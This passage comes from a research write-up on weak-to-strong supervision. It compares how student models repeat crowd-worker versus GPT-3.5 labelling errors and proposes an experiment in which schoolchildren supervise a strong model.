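| Crowd workers, majority vote | 63.4 | 70.5 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Crowd workers, correct label if anyone gave it | 84.7 | 86.7 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.4 | 62.6 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

Compared with simulated errors, real errors reduced the gap recovered by about the same amount for the crowd (0.16) and GPT-3.5 (0.18). These figures are approximate because the labels were scored on the training sentences and the student on the test sentences. The difference looks larger in the student's F1. Students trained on simulated errors scored 6.0 points higher than students trained on GPT-3.5's real errors, but only 1.8 points higher than students trained on the crowd's majority vote. The F1 comparison understates the harm from the crowd's errors because the simulated crowd labels were less accurate than the real ones.

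The middle row covers errors that every crowd worker made. Compared with simulated errors, these lowered the student's performance the most, by 0.36 of the gap. This fits the idea that mistakes shared by many people are especially easy to copy. But the gap is small, so a one-point change in F1 would shift the result by about 0.1.

Merdjanovska and colleagues found that the student memorised real errors almost immediately and simulated errors only later, but their results show no sign that it copied the crowd's errors more than GPT-3.5's. But these results are weak evidence about the imitation-saliency argument. The student was older and less capable than GPT-3.5, so the experiment had no weak supervisor, and the student probably knew much less about human mistakes than a current large model does. The two sources' errors also differed in kind, since most of the crowd's errors were missing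 names, while GPT-3.5 often marked ordinary words as names.

### An experiment with equally accurate labels

No published study appears to have trained the same strong student on human labels and weak-model labels of equal accuracy. Burns and colleagues suggest a way to do it: have third-grade schoolchildren, who are about eight or nine years old, supervise a strong model, and check whether the results resemble those with weak models. They do not work out the design, but a careful version could go as follows:

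1. Choose four-option science questions with known answers, and keep all four options.
2. Have several children answer each question, and ask some of them the same questions again later to measure their consistency.
3. Finetune small models on correct answers to other questions, and select one that is as accurate as a single child's answers, both overall and within each topic. Select another that matches the accuracy of the children's majority vote.
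4. Finetune copies of the same strong model on each set of answers, with the same questions and training settings. Train further copies on labels with equally many errors placed at random, and a ceiling on correct answers.
5. Test all of them on new questions that the children and small models have also answered.

The main result for each supervisor would be the share of its errors that the student repeats, counting only errors the ceiling model avoids. Researchers should then subtract how often the student trained on the other supervisor's labels gives the same wrong answers, as in the two-supervisor control suggested by the distillation experiments. Matching the supervisors' accuracy would not be enough on its own, because the ceiling model may share more errors with the small model than with the children.

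If the imitation-saliency argument is right, the student should repeat more of the children's avoidable errors than the small model's. This difference should also appear with fewer labels and be larger for students that predict people better. If consistency matters more than familiarity, the student should copy the small model's answers more than a single child's, and training on the children's majority vote should narrow or reverse that difference.

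The experiment would have to be fairly large. Goel and colleagues' student models repeated 28% of their supervisors' avoidable errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 35%, researchers would need about 690 such errors from each supervisor. If the supervisors are 70% accurate and the ceiling model avoids half of their errors, that means about 4,600 test questions. Training would take another 5,000 questions. If each child answered 40 questions, researchers would need 240 children to get one answer to each question, or 1,200 to get five.

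Researchers could run a cheaper test by finetuning a much stronger student on each of two existing sets of labels for the same sentences, one human and one from a language model. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) produced new language-model labels for the NoiseBench sentences, with F1 scores from 75.1 to 85.0. The best are about as accurate as the crowd labels that scored 84.7. But those crowd labels were chosen from workers' answers using the correct labels, so they overrepresent errors that every worker made. A current model may also have seen the correct labels in pretraining, since they have been public for years. Finally, the mix of errors in the language-model labels changed with the prompt, so a fair test would need several sets made with different prompts.

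Schoolchildren also differ from the people who would supervise a superhuman system. Their mistakes often come from not having learned something, as a small model's do. Adult experts reviewing work beyond their understanding may instead err by trusting a confident explanation or a tidy layout. Pretraining text probably contains far more writing by such adults than by eight-year-olds, so a student model might predict their errors more easily. Adults answering graduate-level questions outside their field would resemble these supervisors more closely, though researchers would need to already know the answers.
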